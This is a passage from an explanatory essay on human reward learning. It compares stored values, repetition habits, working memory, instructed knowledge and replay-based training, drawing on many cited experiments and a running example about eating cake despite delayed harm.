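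The player has to look only one step ahead. That step takes almost no time, and she has usually been told in advance that it exists. A high w therefore would not establish foresight either, because her search could still stop well short of a harm ten steps away.

The stakes are also very small, and none of the players was choosing while hungry with food in view. Players earned 20 pence per win in the original study and 0.2 Swiss francs in Grosskurth's. In the Madrid study, only the three best scorers in each group won anything, and they received 25 euros each.

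Daw and colleagues made the game's rewards drift, partly because constant change should keep planning useful. In a kitchen, the pleasure of a slice of cake hardly changes from one year to the next, which favours stored values. People may therefore plan less in a familiar kitchen than their choices in the game suggest.

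## Whether the fast system learns values at all

A woman who has eaten cake in her kitchen at nine on hundreds of evenings might eat it tonight because she has learned to value it, or simply because she has repeated the action so often there. Some researchers now think that much of what psychologists have attributed to model-free learning is this kind of repetition, aided by short-term memory. If they are right, the automatic part of her choice includes no estimate of what cake is worth, so it ignores harms altogether rather than giving delayed ones too little weight.

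### Repetition without reward

Besides the law of effect, Thorndike proposed a law of exercise. As *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recounts, it holds that people tend to repeat previous actions regardless of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned this neglected idea into a formal model. Taking an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, whatever happens next. The rule looks very like the one for stored values:

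new V = V + α(r − V)

new H = H + α(a − H)

The first line is the temporal-difference update for a choice that leads to no further states, so the term γV′ drops out. In the second line, which has no reward term, H is the strength of the habit. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a version in which a is 1 for the action the person took and 0 for the one they didn't take.

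Suppose α is 0.1, the woman has eaten cake on twenty evenings in a row, and her stored value has settled at 4. Her habit strength has climbed from 0 to 0.88. Tonight the cake makes her ill at once, for a total reward of −2. The stored value drops to 3.4, while the habit strength rises to 0.89. If she had gone to bed without eating, the stored value would have stayed at 4, because she would have learned nothing new about cake, and the habit strength would have fallen to 0.79. Bad experiences lower the stored value, but this kind of habit weakens only when she does something else.

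The rule cannot find good actions by itself, so something else has to start the animal pressing the lever. After that, the model reproduces the main results from rats, including insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of the reward schedule on how quickly habits form. Results like these made up much of the evidence for the 2005 proposal.

The two-step task is harder for this account to explain. A win makes people more likely to repeat their first choice, and a rule that ignores outcomes can't produce that effect. Feher da Silva and Hare showed that planners with a wrong model of the game could produce it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had already suggested another explanation: people join the two key presses of a trial into one unit, such as left-then-right. If the unit is rewarded, a goal-directed system chooses it again, and the person makes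 both presses without attending to where the first one led.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with 15 people, who each played 270 trials. They looked at trials on which the player reached a different slot machine from the one on the previous trial. A learner with separate stored values for each machine has no reason to repeat its previous second press there. But when people had just won and had repeated their first press, they tended to repeat the second as well. The study is small, and Dezfouli and Balleine don't claim to have excluded every model-free account, but it shows how an apparent sign of stored values can come from a planner choosing a ready-made routine.

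### Separating memory from slow learning

In most laboratory games, repetition and value learning are almost impossible to distinguish, because people soon settle on the more rewarding option and then repeat it. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, showed this with a simulated player choosing between two options. With only a repetition habit, the player chose at random. When the habit shared control equally with a crude memory of the last reward from each option, the memory led the player to choose the better option often enough that the habit came to favour it, much as stored values would.

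Telling the two apart requires a task in which people can repeat the same mistake. Collins reanalysed seven datasets from such a task, covering 594 people, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia. Players see one picture at a time, such as a cat or a cow, and press one of three keys. Each picture has one correct key, and the screen immediately shows whether the press was right. A block contains two to six pictures, each shown ten to fifteen times.

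Varying the number of pictures in a block shows the role of working memory, which can hold only a few at a time. With two pictures, people make almost no mistakes once they have seen the answers, but with six they improve only gradually. Stored values have no such limit, so earlier work had concluded that a fast, forgetful memory handles the small blocks and a slow value learner contributes more as the blocks get bigger.

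Collins tested that conclusion using the two wrong keys for each picture. Suppose a player has wrongly pressed the left key for the cow twice and has never tried the other wrong key. A value learner has lowered its estimate for the left key, so its next mistake should more often be on the other one. A repetition habit has become stronger for the left key, so the next mistake should more often be on the left key again. For each error, Collins counted how often the player had already made each of the two possible mistakes.

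In small blocks, people avoided wrong keys they had tried before. In blocks of six pictures, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that had such blocks. In two datasets, late errors in the large blocks even tended to fall on the wrong key that the person had pressed more often. Careless pressing doesn't explain why the avoidance disappeared, because enough of it to hide the avoidance would have made people far less accurate than they were.

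Models that combined memory with a value learner predicted that people would avoid past mistakes more than they did, even when the value learner ignored negative feedback. Memory still guides some choices in a block of six, so the slow process must make people more likely to repeat their mistakes. The best-fitting model did this by treating "incorrect" like "correct". If every key starts at 1/3 and α is 0.1, one wrong press lowers a stored value to 0.30 but raises a habit strength to 0.40.

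Outcomes can still affect the slow process in this model. Collins allowed for a lower learning rate after errors, so a wrong press could strengthen a key less than a right press did, but could never weaken it. In one dataset, wrong keys lost a point in half the blocks, and the 30 players behaved no differently in those blocks.

These results might hold only when feedback is perfectly reliable and nobody needs to average over rewards, so Collins also fitted data from 34 people whose feedback was misleading 8% or 23% of the time. The combination of memory and habit again fitted best. However, the memory process in this version could average over several trials, which makes it somewhat like a value learner that forgets quickly and can handle only a few pictures. Collins argues that it still isn't what researchers normally mean by model-free learning. That is fair, but the dispute is then partly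 about how much a process can forget and still count as a value learner.

Adding a standard value learner as a third process did not improve the fit. But the three-part model could also reproduce the pattern of errors, so Collins doesn't rule out a value learner that contributes little to this task.

### What a running score leaves out

Another way to test stored values is to measure how much of people's behaviour any rule based on them can predict. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. On each trial, a player chose one of four options and immediately received between 1 and 100 points. The number of points each option gave drifted over the 150 trials of a block.

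The researchers compared many versions of the classical model and kept the best, which updates a stored value for the chosen option, gradually reduces the values of the other options, and adds a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They also trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one trial to the next and has no built-in representation of value. They trained both models on data from 690 people and tested them on the choices of 86 others. The classical model predicted 60.6% of choices correctly and the network 68.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

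A network like this predicts well but explains little, so Eckstein and colleagues built hybrid models, starting with the classical model and relaxing one restriction at a time.

| Model | What can affect the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | Its old value and the latest reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| First hybrid | The same two things, by any formula | 60.8% |
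| Second hybrid | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Third hybrid | The latest reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Recurrent network | Anything in the history of the block | 68.3% |

The first hybrid hardly improved on the classical model and learned nearly the same formula. So the classical model's problem is that it lacks a memory separate from the scores, not that researchers have chosen the wrong equation for updating a score. In the third hybrid, some parts of this memory reflected the last few rewards and others the whole block, and together they changed how strongly a given number of points affected the next choice. This hybrid no longer used the old value of the chosen option in the calculation.

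People were more likely to choose an option again after it paid 40 and then 60 than after it paid 80 and then 60, as if they expected the improvement to continue. A running average fails to explain this, because it is higher after 80 and 60 and would make a classical learner more likely to choose the option again in that case.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, reached a similar result by having a language model write and refine short programs that predict choices. In their programs for the four-option game, the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. This implies that a high reward on the last trial should encourage people to repeat a choice, but earlier high rewards should encourage them to switch.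 The researchers then found this pattern in the data.

Their programs for other species were different. The fruit fly programs kept a fairly conventional error-correcting update. The programs for rats playing a two-step task usually included both planned and stored values, but removing the stored values made little or no difference to the fit. Kasenberg and colleagues treat such programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict choices without working the way a brain does.

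The same caution applies to the hybrids. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so part of the gain over the classical model could come from detecting what kind of player someone is, though their additional checks suggest that this isn't the main reason. Their result also differs from Collins's in an important way, because the third hybrid responds to reward on every trial and lacks only the gradually adjusted score, whereas Collins's model keeps a gradual process that doesn't track reward.

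### A dopamine signal for actions

Until recently, the repetition rule had no known teaching signal in the brain, whereas stored values had the dopamine prediction error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a candidate in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and barely responded to the reward.

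This second signal behaved like a − H, the bracketed term in the repetition rule, which is large when an action is unexpected in its situation. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Larger or smaller rewards than usual didn't significantly change it. Artificially triggering this dopamine as the mice chose made them more likely over the session to go the same way for the same sound, but didn't affect their choice on that trial. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no effect.

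The mice in this experiment seem to need both repetition and value learning. In simulations, a learner with only the action signal never mastered the task, and one with both signals learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly about 65% of the time. This fits the idea that mice first find the right response through reward-based learning, and that repetition then comes to control it.

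The tail of the striatum may also have more than one function. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their mice. Dopamine elsewhere also responds to more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. A planner could use this signal to build its transition model.

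### The trouble with making habits in the laboratory

Habits have been hard to induce in people, though they should be easy to induce if repetition alone builds them. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts. An earlier study had found that long training made people insensitive to the devaluation of a snack, but when several laboratories repeated it, people with twelve training sessions were not significantly less sensitive than people with two. Tests that change the link between action and reward have not helped much either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) could not detect habits with a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

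At least one attempt has succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life, in which longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the players who were more engaged, and so got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was also associated with goal-directed behaviour, even though it is usually equated with habit.

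In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of repetition itself. They preregistered the study and trained 220 people over five days. In one task, people chose between pairs of shapes worth fixed numbers of points. Two shapes might both be worth 5 points, but people chose one more often because it usually appeared beside a worse shape, while the other usually appeared beside a better one. In the final test, people chose between these two shapes for the first time.

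People did favour the shape they had chosen more often, and they chose it faster, but they didn't like it any better. Past choices influenced choice about a tenth as much as the points did. In another task, a frame on the screen told people which figure to pick, and nobody received a reward. Afterwards, people still leaned slightly towards the figures they had picked more often (p = 0.039).

Nebe and colleagues' comparisons of computational models gave less clear results. Their preregistered comparison favoured a model with value learning and no effect of repetition, but a later, exploratory one strongly favoured a model in which more weight on repetition means less on value. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, published in May 2026, also concludes from its modelling that habits grow only through repetition. So repetition probably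 affects human choices, but the best direct test found a small effect. Points had a large effect in that test, but this doesn't establish that people had stored values in the model-free sense, because nearly all of them could say afterwards what most of the shapes were worth.

The same 220 people each completed five of six supposed measures of habit, which included the two-step task and two devaluation tests. Their scores on the different measures were almost unrelated. Looking model-free in the two-step task evidently has a different cause from continuing to respond for a snack one no longer wants, or preferring a shape because one has often picked it.

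### The case for value learning elsewhere

Defenders of value learning can reply that people had little need for it in these human experiments. People saw the result of each choice within about a second and a block lasted minutes, conditions that suit working memory well. Since no choice led to another state, Eckstein and colleagues dropped the term γV′ from the classical model, as researchers usually do for such games. They therefore tested whether people keep a running average of immediate rewards, but not whether people pass value back from later states to earlier ones, which is the part of temporal-difference learning that deals with delay. Walsh and Anderson's brain recordings, described earlier, are relevant to that second question but don't settle it.

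Some results also count against pure repetition. Collins points to studies in which people took a test without feedback long after learning, when working memory could no longer help. Their choices depended on what they had learned slowly, in line with standard accounts of value learning. In the 2023 experiment described earlier, people tended to return to a screen position that had just won. Pure repetition can't explain this, because it would have drawn them back just as strongly after a loss.

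This evidence makes it unlikely that reward shapes automatic behaviour only through memory and planning, though it doesn't show that people store values for cake. The mouse experiment suggests a sensible compromise, in which a value learner is important while a response is new and repetition maintains it later. If so, repetition would mostly explain why someone who has eaten cake at nine for years still does.

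### What each account predicts about a late cost

The accounts' predictions differ most for heartburn that comes four hours after the cake. No experiment described here tested a delay like that, so these predictions are extrapolated from the learning rules.

| What drives the eating | What the heartburn changes | What would make her eat less cake |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | The value of cake, if a trace or distinguishable states connect the two | Eating it and suffering for it, many times |
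| Repetition habit | Nothing | Doing something else at nine |
| Working memory | Nothing, unless she still has the cake in mind | A bad result that comes at once |
| A learned sequence | What a planner expects from the whole routine, if it makes the connection | Predicting the harm before she starts |

The repetition rule contains no discount factor, so a person who acts on it is neither patient nor impatient. In the earlier example of a snack that causes heartburn ten steps later, the one-step value learner stopped favoring the snack on about the 128th repetition. By then, a repetition habit with the same learning rate would be very close to its maximum of 1, because eating the snack strengthens the habit equally whether or not heartburn follows.

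But such a habit is just as insensitive to immediate harm, so repetition alone can't explain why people neglect late harms in particular, whereas memory and habit together can. If cake tasted foul, she would remember that next time and choose something else, which would then become the habit. Because cake tastes good at the first bite and hurts only hours later, she remembers the taste and chooses it again, and repetition turns the choice into a lasting habit. She would end up neglecting the late harm even though neither process discounts the future.

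## Learning from experience and learning from being told

A doctor needs only a minute to tell the woman that eating cake every night for years may give her diabetes. On the two-system account, her model-based system can use the warning at once, but her model-free values stay the same because only experience changes them. Researchers can't test this on rats because they can't explain a task to a rat. With people, they can let everyone learn a game by playing it, then explain how it works and see what changes.

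### The two-step task without instructions

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) did this with 204 people in Lisbon and New York, in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*. They simplified the two-step task so that it needed almost no introduction. Players first pressed the up or down arrow to choose one of two circles in the middle of the screen. A circle on the left or right then lit up, and pressing its arrow brought either a coin or nothing. One first choice led to the left circle 80% of the time, and the other led to the right circle just as often. For most stretches, one side paid out on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the better side changed occasionally.

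Players knew only that the arrow keys controlled the screen, that a coin meant money and that they should win as many coins as possible. They played four sessions of 300 trials in one day. The main results come from 67 healthy volunteers for whom the links between first choices and sides never changed.

In the first session these volunteers behaved like model-free learners. Winning a coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice, whether the coin had followed a common or a rare transition, and there was no reliable sign of planning. By the third session planning had increased a little on average, but a test on each person's choices detected it in only 10 of the 67. With the threshold the researchers used, about three people would pass that test by chance even if nobody planned. Planning also helped in this version of the game, since people whose choices showed more of it won more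 coins (a correlation of 0.41).

Players could go as fast as they liked, so they may have been rushing. To check, the researchers made 20 more people wait a second before each press. Only three of them were detectably planning by the third session.

Rats that learn to press a lever usually shift in the opposite direction, from using knowledge of the outcome to ignoring it. The 2005 theory explains this by giving planning an advantage early in training, but planning has that advantage only if the learner already knows what kind of model to fill in. These players had to discover that the side mattered, and because the rewards kept changing, their stored values never became reliable.

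In the first session, people took about 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They had evidently learned which side to expect and were getting ready to press that key, even though this knowledge had no detectable effect on their first choice at that stage. So people do learn from experience what leads to what, but they don't necessarily use it to decide. In the same way, someone might come to expect a bad night after eating cake, and go to bed prepared for it, without the expectation ever affecting whether she buys cake.

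Planners with a wrong model of the two-step task can look partly model-free, but Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. They tested three models of planners with mistaken beliefs about the task, and all three fit the data worse than the standard models. Simulated planners of this kind also respond strongly to the difference between common and rare transitions, unlike the volunteers in the first session. And coins influenced choices from the first trials, before anyone could have developed an elaborate wrong theory.

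That answers the objection about wrong models well, but it doesn't show that the players were slowly adjusting stored values. Someone who simply remembers that the last press brought a coin and presses the same key again would produce the same pattern.

### What one explanation changed

After the third session, the researchers explained the game to some of the players. Until then, 57 of the healthy volunteers had shown no detectable planning. Of the 41 who heard the explanation, 21 planned in the fourth session, compared with one of the 16 who continued without it.

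The study also included people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and people with other mood and anxiety disorders. Among those not yet planning, the explanation led 15 of 41 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 of 37 people with the other disorders to plan detectably. The people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had learned less of the structure from experience than the healthy volunteers had, but their average gain from the explanation was not reliably smaller.

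A short explanation therefore improved planning far more than 900 trials of practice did, which strongly supports the idea that the planning system learns from words. But 20 of the 41 healthy volunteers who heard the explanation still showed no detectable planning. In a harder version, where the links between choices and sides also reversed occasionally, explaining the game had no clear effect. The practice may have mattered too, because the 900 trials gave people experience they could relate the explanation to.

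The explanation also seems to have changed model-free learning, which the simple account doesn't predict. In the fitted model, the stored value of the first choice moves after each trial towards this target:

λ × reward + (1 − λ) × stored value of the side reached

The fitted λ fell by 0.23 after the explanation in the healthy volunteers, and it also fell in both patient groups. Players therefore judged the first choice more by the side it led to and less by the coin. If a player reaches a side with a stored value of 0.7 and gets no coin, the target for the first choice's value is 0.14 with λ = 0.8 but 0.30 with λ = 0.57, so the missing coin counts less against that choice.

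Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the explanation led people to treat left and right as distinct states, so they could learn a separate value for each. In every group, λ fell most in the people whose planning increased most. If they are right, words can help a model-free learner without directly changing its values, by distinguishing the situations that need separate ones. In the earlier example, a learner couldn't connect a snack with its later harm because the states looked alike. A doctor might separate those states by teaching a patient to notice how her stomach feels an hour after eating cake, and the patient could then learn the value of each from ordinary experience.

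It is less clear that the explanation weakened model-free choice. The fitted influence of stored values fell in the volunteers who heard it, but not reliably more than in those who didn't.

### False advice

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) falsely told people that a particular symbol was the best or the worst, then had them choose between symbols that paid out with different probabilities. The advice continued to influence their choices despite the results they saw, which suggests that experience does not always determine stored values.

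Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed data from 103 people. Players saw six Japanese characters in three fixed pairs and chose between the two characters in each pair 80 times. The instructions recommended one character, D, as the best of all six, but it was the worse of its pair. Another character, F, gave equally poor rewards in a different pair, but the instructions gave no advice about it.

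In the fitted statistical model, a typical player chose the better character about 66% of the time in the pair with F, but only about 43% in the pair with D. Players gradually learned to avoid D. Yet when they later had to choose between D and F, which had given equal rewards, the odds were nearly five to one in favour of D.

Doll and colleagues proposed two ways advice could do this. In one, the striatum learns the true values, but the prefrontal cortex overrides it at the moment of choice. In the other, the advice distorts the learning itself, so outcomes that agree with the advice count for more and those that contradict it count for less.

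The two can look identical from outside, so it helps to put numbers on them. Suppose D pays 30% of the time and its partner 70%, and the learning rate is 0.1. An undistorted learner's values settle at about 0.30 and 0.70. If advice triples the learning rate after D wins and divides it by three after D loses, the value of D settles where the two pulls balance:

0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.7 × 0.033 × V

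which gives V = 0.79. This learner has come to value the worse option more, and further experience won't correct it. The other kind of learner has an accurate 0.30 for D but adds a bonus when choosing, and any bonus above 0.40 makes it prefer D. Take away the bonus and it chooses correctly straight away.

Researchers have not settled which of these happens in people. A model in which advice distorts learning best fitted Doll and colleagues' data, but Tardiff and colleagues found that a fixed bonus at the moment of choice fitted theirs better. The difference matters for someone trying to change her diet. Advice that distorts learning would slowly change what she finds attractive, and that change could last after she has forgotten the advice. A bonus helps only while she still applies it, and she may stop doing so when she is tired in the evening.

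Both accounts involve the prefrontal cortex, and some evidence supports this. When Tardiff and colleagues applied a weak current intended to increase activity there, people were slower to abandon the false advice, but only early in training. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* describes an earlier comparison of 48 patients with 38 healthy people, in which the patients were less biased by false advice and so did better. The researchers attributed the reduced bias to weaker communication between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Neither result is strong enough to decide between the two mechanisms.

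### Words in the striatum

Activity in the striatum depends on what people have been told, which shouldn't happen if the striatum held stored values that only experience could change. Li, Delgado and Phelps (2010), in *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, compared learning by trial and error with learning after people had been told how likely each cue was to bring a reward. People chose better when they knew the probabilities, and feedback produced a weaker learning signal in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, perhaps because people who already know the odds have little to learn from one more win or loss.

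*Initial learning in the brain* reports a seemingly opposite result: activity in the ventral striatum rose more during learning when people followed instructions than when they learned by trial and error. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns the response to feedback and the second concerns a general rise in activity during learning. Both can be explained without assuming that instructions change the values learned in the striatum.

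The contrast between instruction and experience is sharper when people learn about unpleasant outcomes. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* compared people who were told which cue would be followed by an unpleasant outcome, and told again when the cues switched roles, with people who had to learn this from experience. In the informed group, activity in the striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, changed with the instructions. The amygdala's response to experience was much the same in both groups and did not change when people were told about the switch.

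The amygdala does seem to learn from experience and not from what a person is told, but the 2005 account placed the stored values in the striatum. Mice also appear to use the amygdala to link a flavour with a later illness. This might be why a person can go on feeling sick at the smell of a food she knows was harmless, though the experiment didn't involve food.

### Described and experienced gambles

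Economists and psychologists have studied the same question with gambles. In a described gamble, a person is told the odds, such as a 5% chance of losing 20 euros. In an experienced gamble, the person presses an unlabelled button repeatedly to learn what it does. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people choose differently in the two cases. They seem to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience.

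Part of the reason is that a person's own experience often includes no rare events. If a dish makes one diner in twenty ill, someone who has eaten it ten times has about a 60% chance of never having been ill from it (0.95¹⁰). She may judge her own evidence correctly and still conclude that the dish is safe.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears when no outcome is rare. People choosing between described options tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but a gamble to a sure loss. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports that the same people showed the opposite pattern when they learned about fifty-fifty gambles from experience. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* reports similar results when people chose directly between experienced and described fifty-fifty options. They preferred the experienced option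 when there was something to gain and the described one when they were trying to limit losses.

These results suggest, as the two-system account would lead us to expect, that people don't convert descriptions and experiences into one common kind of value. We might also expect experience to outweigh description whenever the two conflict, since stored values are supposed to pull people towards the cake.

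Garcia and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options*. Participants first learned by experience what some symbols were worth, then chose between one of those symbols and a gamble with stated odds. They based their choices mostly on the gamble's stated odds and largely neglected what they had learned about the symbol, even when this cost them money.

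When people saw explicit odds, they disregarded their own experience, which is hard to reconcile with the view that experience influences choice strongly and automatically while words influence it weakly. Perhaps a stored value is good enough for choosing between two familiar symbols but hard to compare with a percentage. Or perhaps, as Collins's results suggest, people had less of a stored value than researchers assumed. Either way, whether words or experience prevails depends on how the choice is presented, and everyday choices, such as whether to eat the cake on the counter, usually come without figures.

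### How a planner could train stored values

Nothing in the theory requires the two learners to ignore each other. Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, described in 1990 a design called Dyna in which a model supplies extra practice for the stored values. When it has to act, a Dyna learner just looks up its stored values. Between actions, it repeats four steps:

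1. Pick a state and an action from memory at random.
2. Use the transition model to draw a state that could follow.
3. Use the model to draw a reward.
4. Update the stored value of that action as if all this had just happened.

The fourth step applies the temporal-difference rule given earlier, with V′ as the highest stored value among the actions available in the next state. The update is the same whether the reward is real or simulated.

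In the earlier example of a snack that causes harm ten steps later, the harm took eleven evenings to affect the snack's stored value, even with a learning rate of 1. Now suppose somebody tells the person about the harm, and her planner starts simulating the evening. If it works backwards from the harm, it needs eleven simulated steps, one for each link in the chain, and the snack's value falls to −0.71 before she has eaten another one. If it picks among those eleven links at random, it needs about 121 steps on average, because the links have to come up in the right order. With the more realistic learning rate of 0.1, running through the evening from start to finish would take about 128 simulated evenings, the same as the number of real ones. But a simulated evening can take less time than a real one, and it doesn't cause heartburn.

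### Evidence that people do this

Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, designed a game in which practice of this kind would lead people to a choice that neither the model-free nor the model-based learner would be expected to make alone. Players first saw a black screen and chose between two pictures, A and B. A led to a green screen and B to a blue one, and on either screen they chose again.

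The players first learned these links without any rewards. They then made 20 choices on the black screen only, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1. Next they made 30 choices on the green and blue screens only, where the best picture paid 2 cents on green and 25 on blue. Finally, they made 10 more choices on the black screen. These again paid only for the picture chosen there, but the players didn't see their winnings until the end.

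A model-free learner should still choose A at the end, because it has never gone from B to the 25 cents in one run. A planner that understands the rules should also choose A, because the blue screen no longer counts. But a Dyna learner will have practised going from B to the blue screen during the third phase, which will have raised its stored value for B. It can't remove the later part of the sequence from that value when that part stops mattering, so it chooses B.

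Players chose B about one time in ten before they learned about the second screens, and often about half the time afterwards. The experimenters then distracted some players by making them count tones, and varied who had time to rest.

| Comparison in the final phase | Chose B | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted while learning about the second screens, against undistracted | 41% | 56% |
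| The same comparison in new players | 33% | 53% |
| The same, with 50 trials on the second screens instead of 30 | 54% | 45% |
| Three minutes' rest before the final choices, against no rest (all distracted earlier) | 54% | 40% |
| Distracted during the final choices, against undistracted | 46% | 55% |
| The same, with clearer instructions | 48% | 46% |

Distraction during the third phase reduced the switch to B, as expected if distraction leaves less capacity for practice. Extra trials made up for the distraction, and so did three minutes of sitting quietly and listening to Prokofiev, even though this break gave people no new information. Distraction during the final choices made no significant difference, which suggests that people had already done this practice by then.

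One objection is that players misunderstood the last phase and planned two steps ahead when only one counted. Early versions of the instructions told them to use what they had learned over the whole experiment, which could easily have encouraged this. Gershman and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. But in the last experiment they told people plainly that second choices no longer affected their winnings, and people still chose B nearly half the time. If people were still planning at that point, counting tones should also have disrupted their planning. That argument is weaker than it looks, since other experiments have found that people can plan while distracted in a game they know well, although those people had far more practice.

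A successor representation, which stores predictions of future states, could also explain why B became attractive. It would have stored the prediction that B leads to the blue screen during the first phase, so B's value would rise as soon as the blue screen began to pay. But this doesn't explain why a rest would help. A person might also have used the rest to think "B is the one that leads to the quarters" and remembered it later. That would be planning in advance, not a change in a stored value. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, because a remembered decision and a trained value would both survive distraction.

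Replay in the hippocampus is a plausible way for the brain to do such training. In rats, hippocampal cells replay earlier routes during rest and sleep, and during sleep this activity coincides with activity in the ventral striatum. Such training would also fit the mixed striatal signals that Daw and colleagues found, but Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct neural evidence for the cooperation they propose.

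### Imagining what the cake will do

If people can train stored values in this way, a doctor's warning could eventually change how attractive the woman finds the cake, and not just what she knows about it. The experiments with coins don't show this directly, because players saw the rewards on the second screens for themselves rather than being told about them, and the later reward was only one step away.

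According to the theory, she would have to imagine being in the kitchen, then eating the cake, and then what that leads to. Picturing herself with diabetes wouldn't be enough, because the update changes the value of the action that starts the simulation. Most of the experiments on imagining future events described earlier offer little guidance about this kind of practice, because people in them pictured something like a holiday before choosing between sums of money.

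Real evenings would also work against her. With heartburn, experience eventually agrees with what she imagines. With diabetes, every slice she actually eats ends in an ordinary evening. Suppose a real slice brings +2 and nothing more, and an imagined one jumps straight to the harm and so brings 2 − 3, or −1. If she imagines the harm m times for every slice she eats, and learns equally from both, the stored value settles on average at:

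(2 − m) ÷ (1 + m)

Imagining the harm once per slice leaves the cake's value at +0.5. The value falls below zero only if she imagines the harm more than twice per slice, and it rises again if she stops imagining it. If she had a vivid talk with a doctor and then ate cake for a month, the talk would have almost no lasting effect on the value.

An accurate model would make this worse, because one slice raises the risk of diabetes only very slightly. If she simulated outcomes in proportion to their true odds, she would hardly ever simulate the illness. To train her stored values on it, she would have to imagine it far more often than it is likely to happen, and those values would then overstate the risk.

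She may do better with a goal that she can reach tomorrow. An abstract image that a person has seen only once can work like a reward during learning, with reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, just because it is the current goal. If a lower number on the scales can become a reward in the same way, even a model-free learner could start to learn something from the morning reading, though the reading would still be late and noisy.

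## Which system prevails when the temptation is food

Suppose the woman in the kitchen has a high stored value for the cake and a plan that rules it out. Theorists have proposed several rules for whether the stored value or the plan controls what she does. The two best-known rules both suggest that she will plan less when she is tired, but differ on what happens when she is hungry.

### The less uncertain estimate wins

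Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people act on whichever system's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain, even if it is the lower one. Practice makes the model-free system's stored values less uncertain, but some uncertainty remains because the world may have changed since they were learned. The model-based system, which plans ahead, is less uncertain early in training, but each step of its search can introduce an error, so its uncertainty grows with the number of steps.

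Suppose that after long practice the stored value of an action has an uncertainty of 1.2, measured as a variance, and the planner's uncertainty is 0.5 plus 0.3 for each step it searches. One step from the outcome, the planner's uncertainty is 0.8, so the planner is in control. Three steps away it is 1.4, so the stored value takes over.

Experiments with rats give this some support. To get a pellet, a rat presses a lever and then puts its head into the food tray. After long training, a rat that no longer wants the pellets still presses the lever, but it goes to the tray less. The tray is one step closer to the food, so planning is less prone to error there. Daw and colleagues admit that this evidence is weaker than the rest. In the experiment they reproduce, the difference in tray visits was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

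A dieter who followed this rule might walk to the counter out of habit and then reconsider with the fork in her hand, but she would mainly reconsider the next step, the taste. In the example, a harm ten steps away has an uncertainty of 3.5, so the planner would have the least influence over delayed harms, even though it can predict them better than the model-free system can. The stored value can also be precise but wrong. In the earlier example where all evenings looked alike, hundreds of repetitions would leave very little uncertainty in the learner's estimate that the snack was better than abstaining.

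*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews a later theory in which each system has more influence when its recent prediction errors have been smaller. The theory also includes a built-in bias towards the model-free system, because that system takes less effort. Eating a familiar cake every evening, and finding that it tastes exactly as expected, would then strengthen the model-free system's influence each time.

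### Planning when it pays

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, proposed that people compare what each system earns in the task at hand and subtract a cost for the effort of planning. A person plans if:

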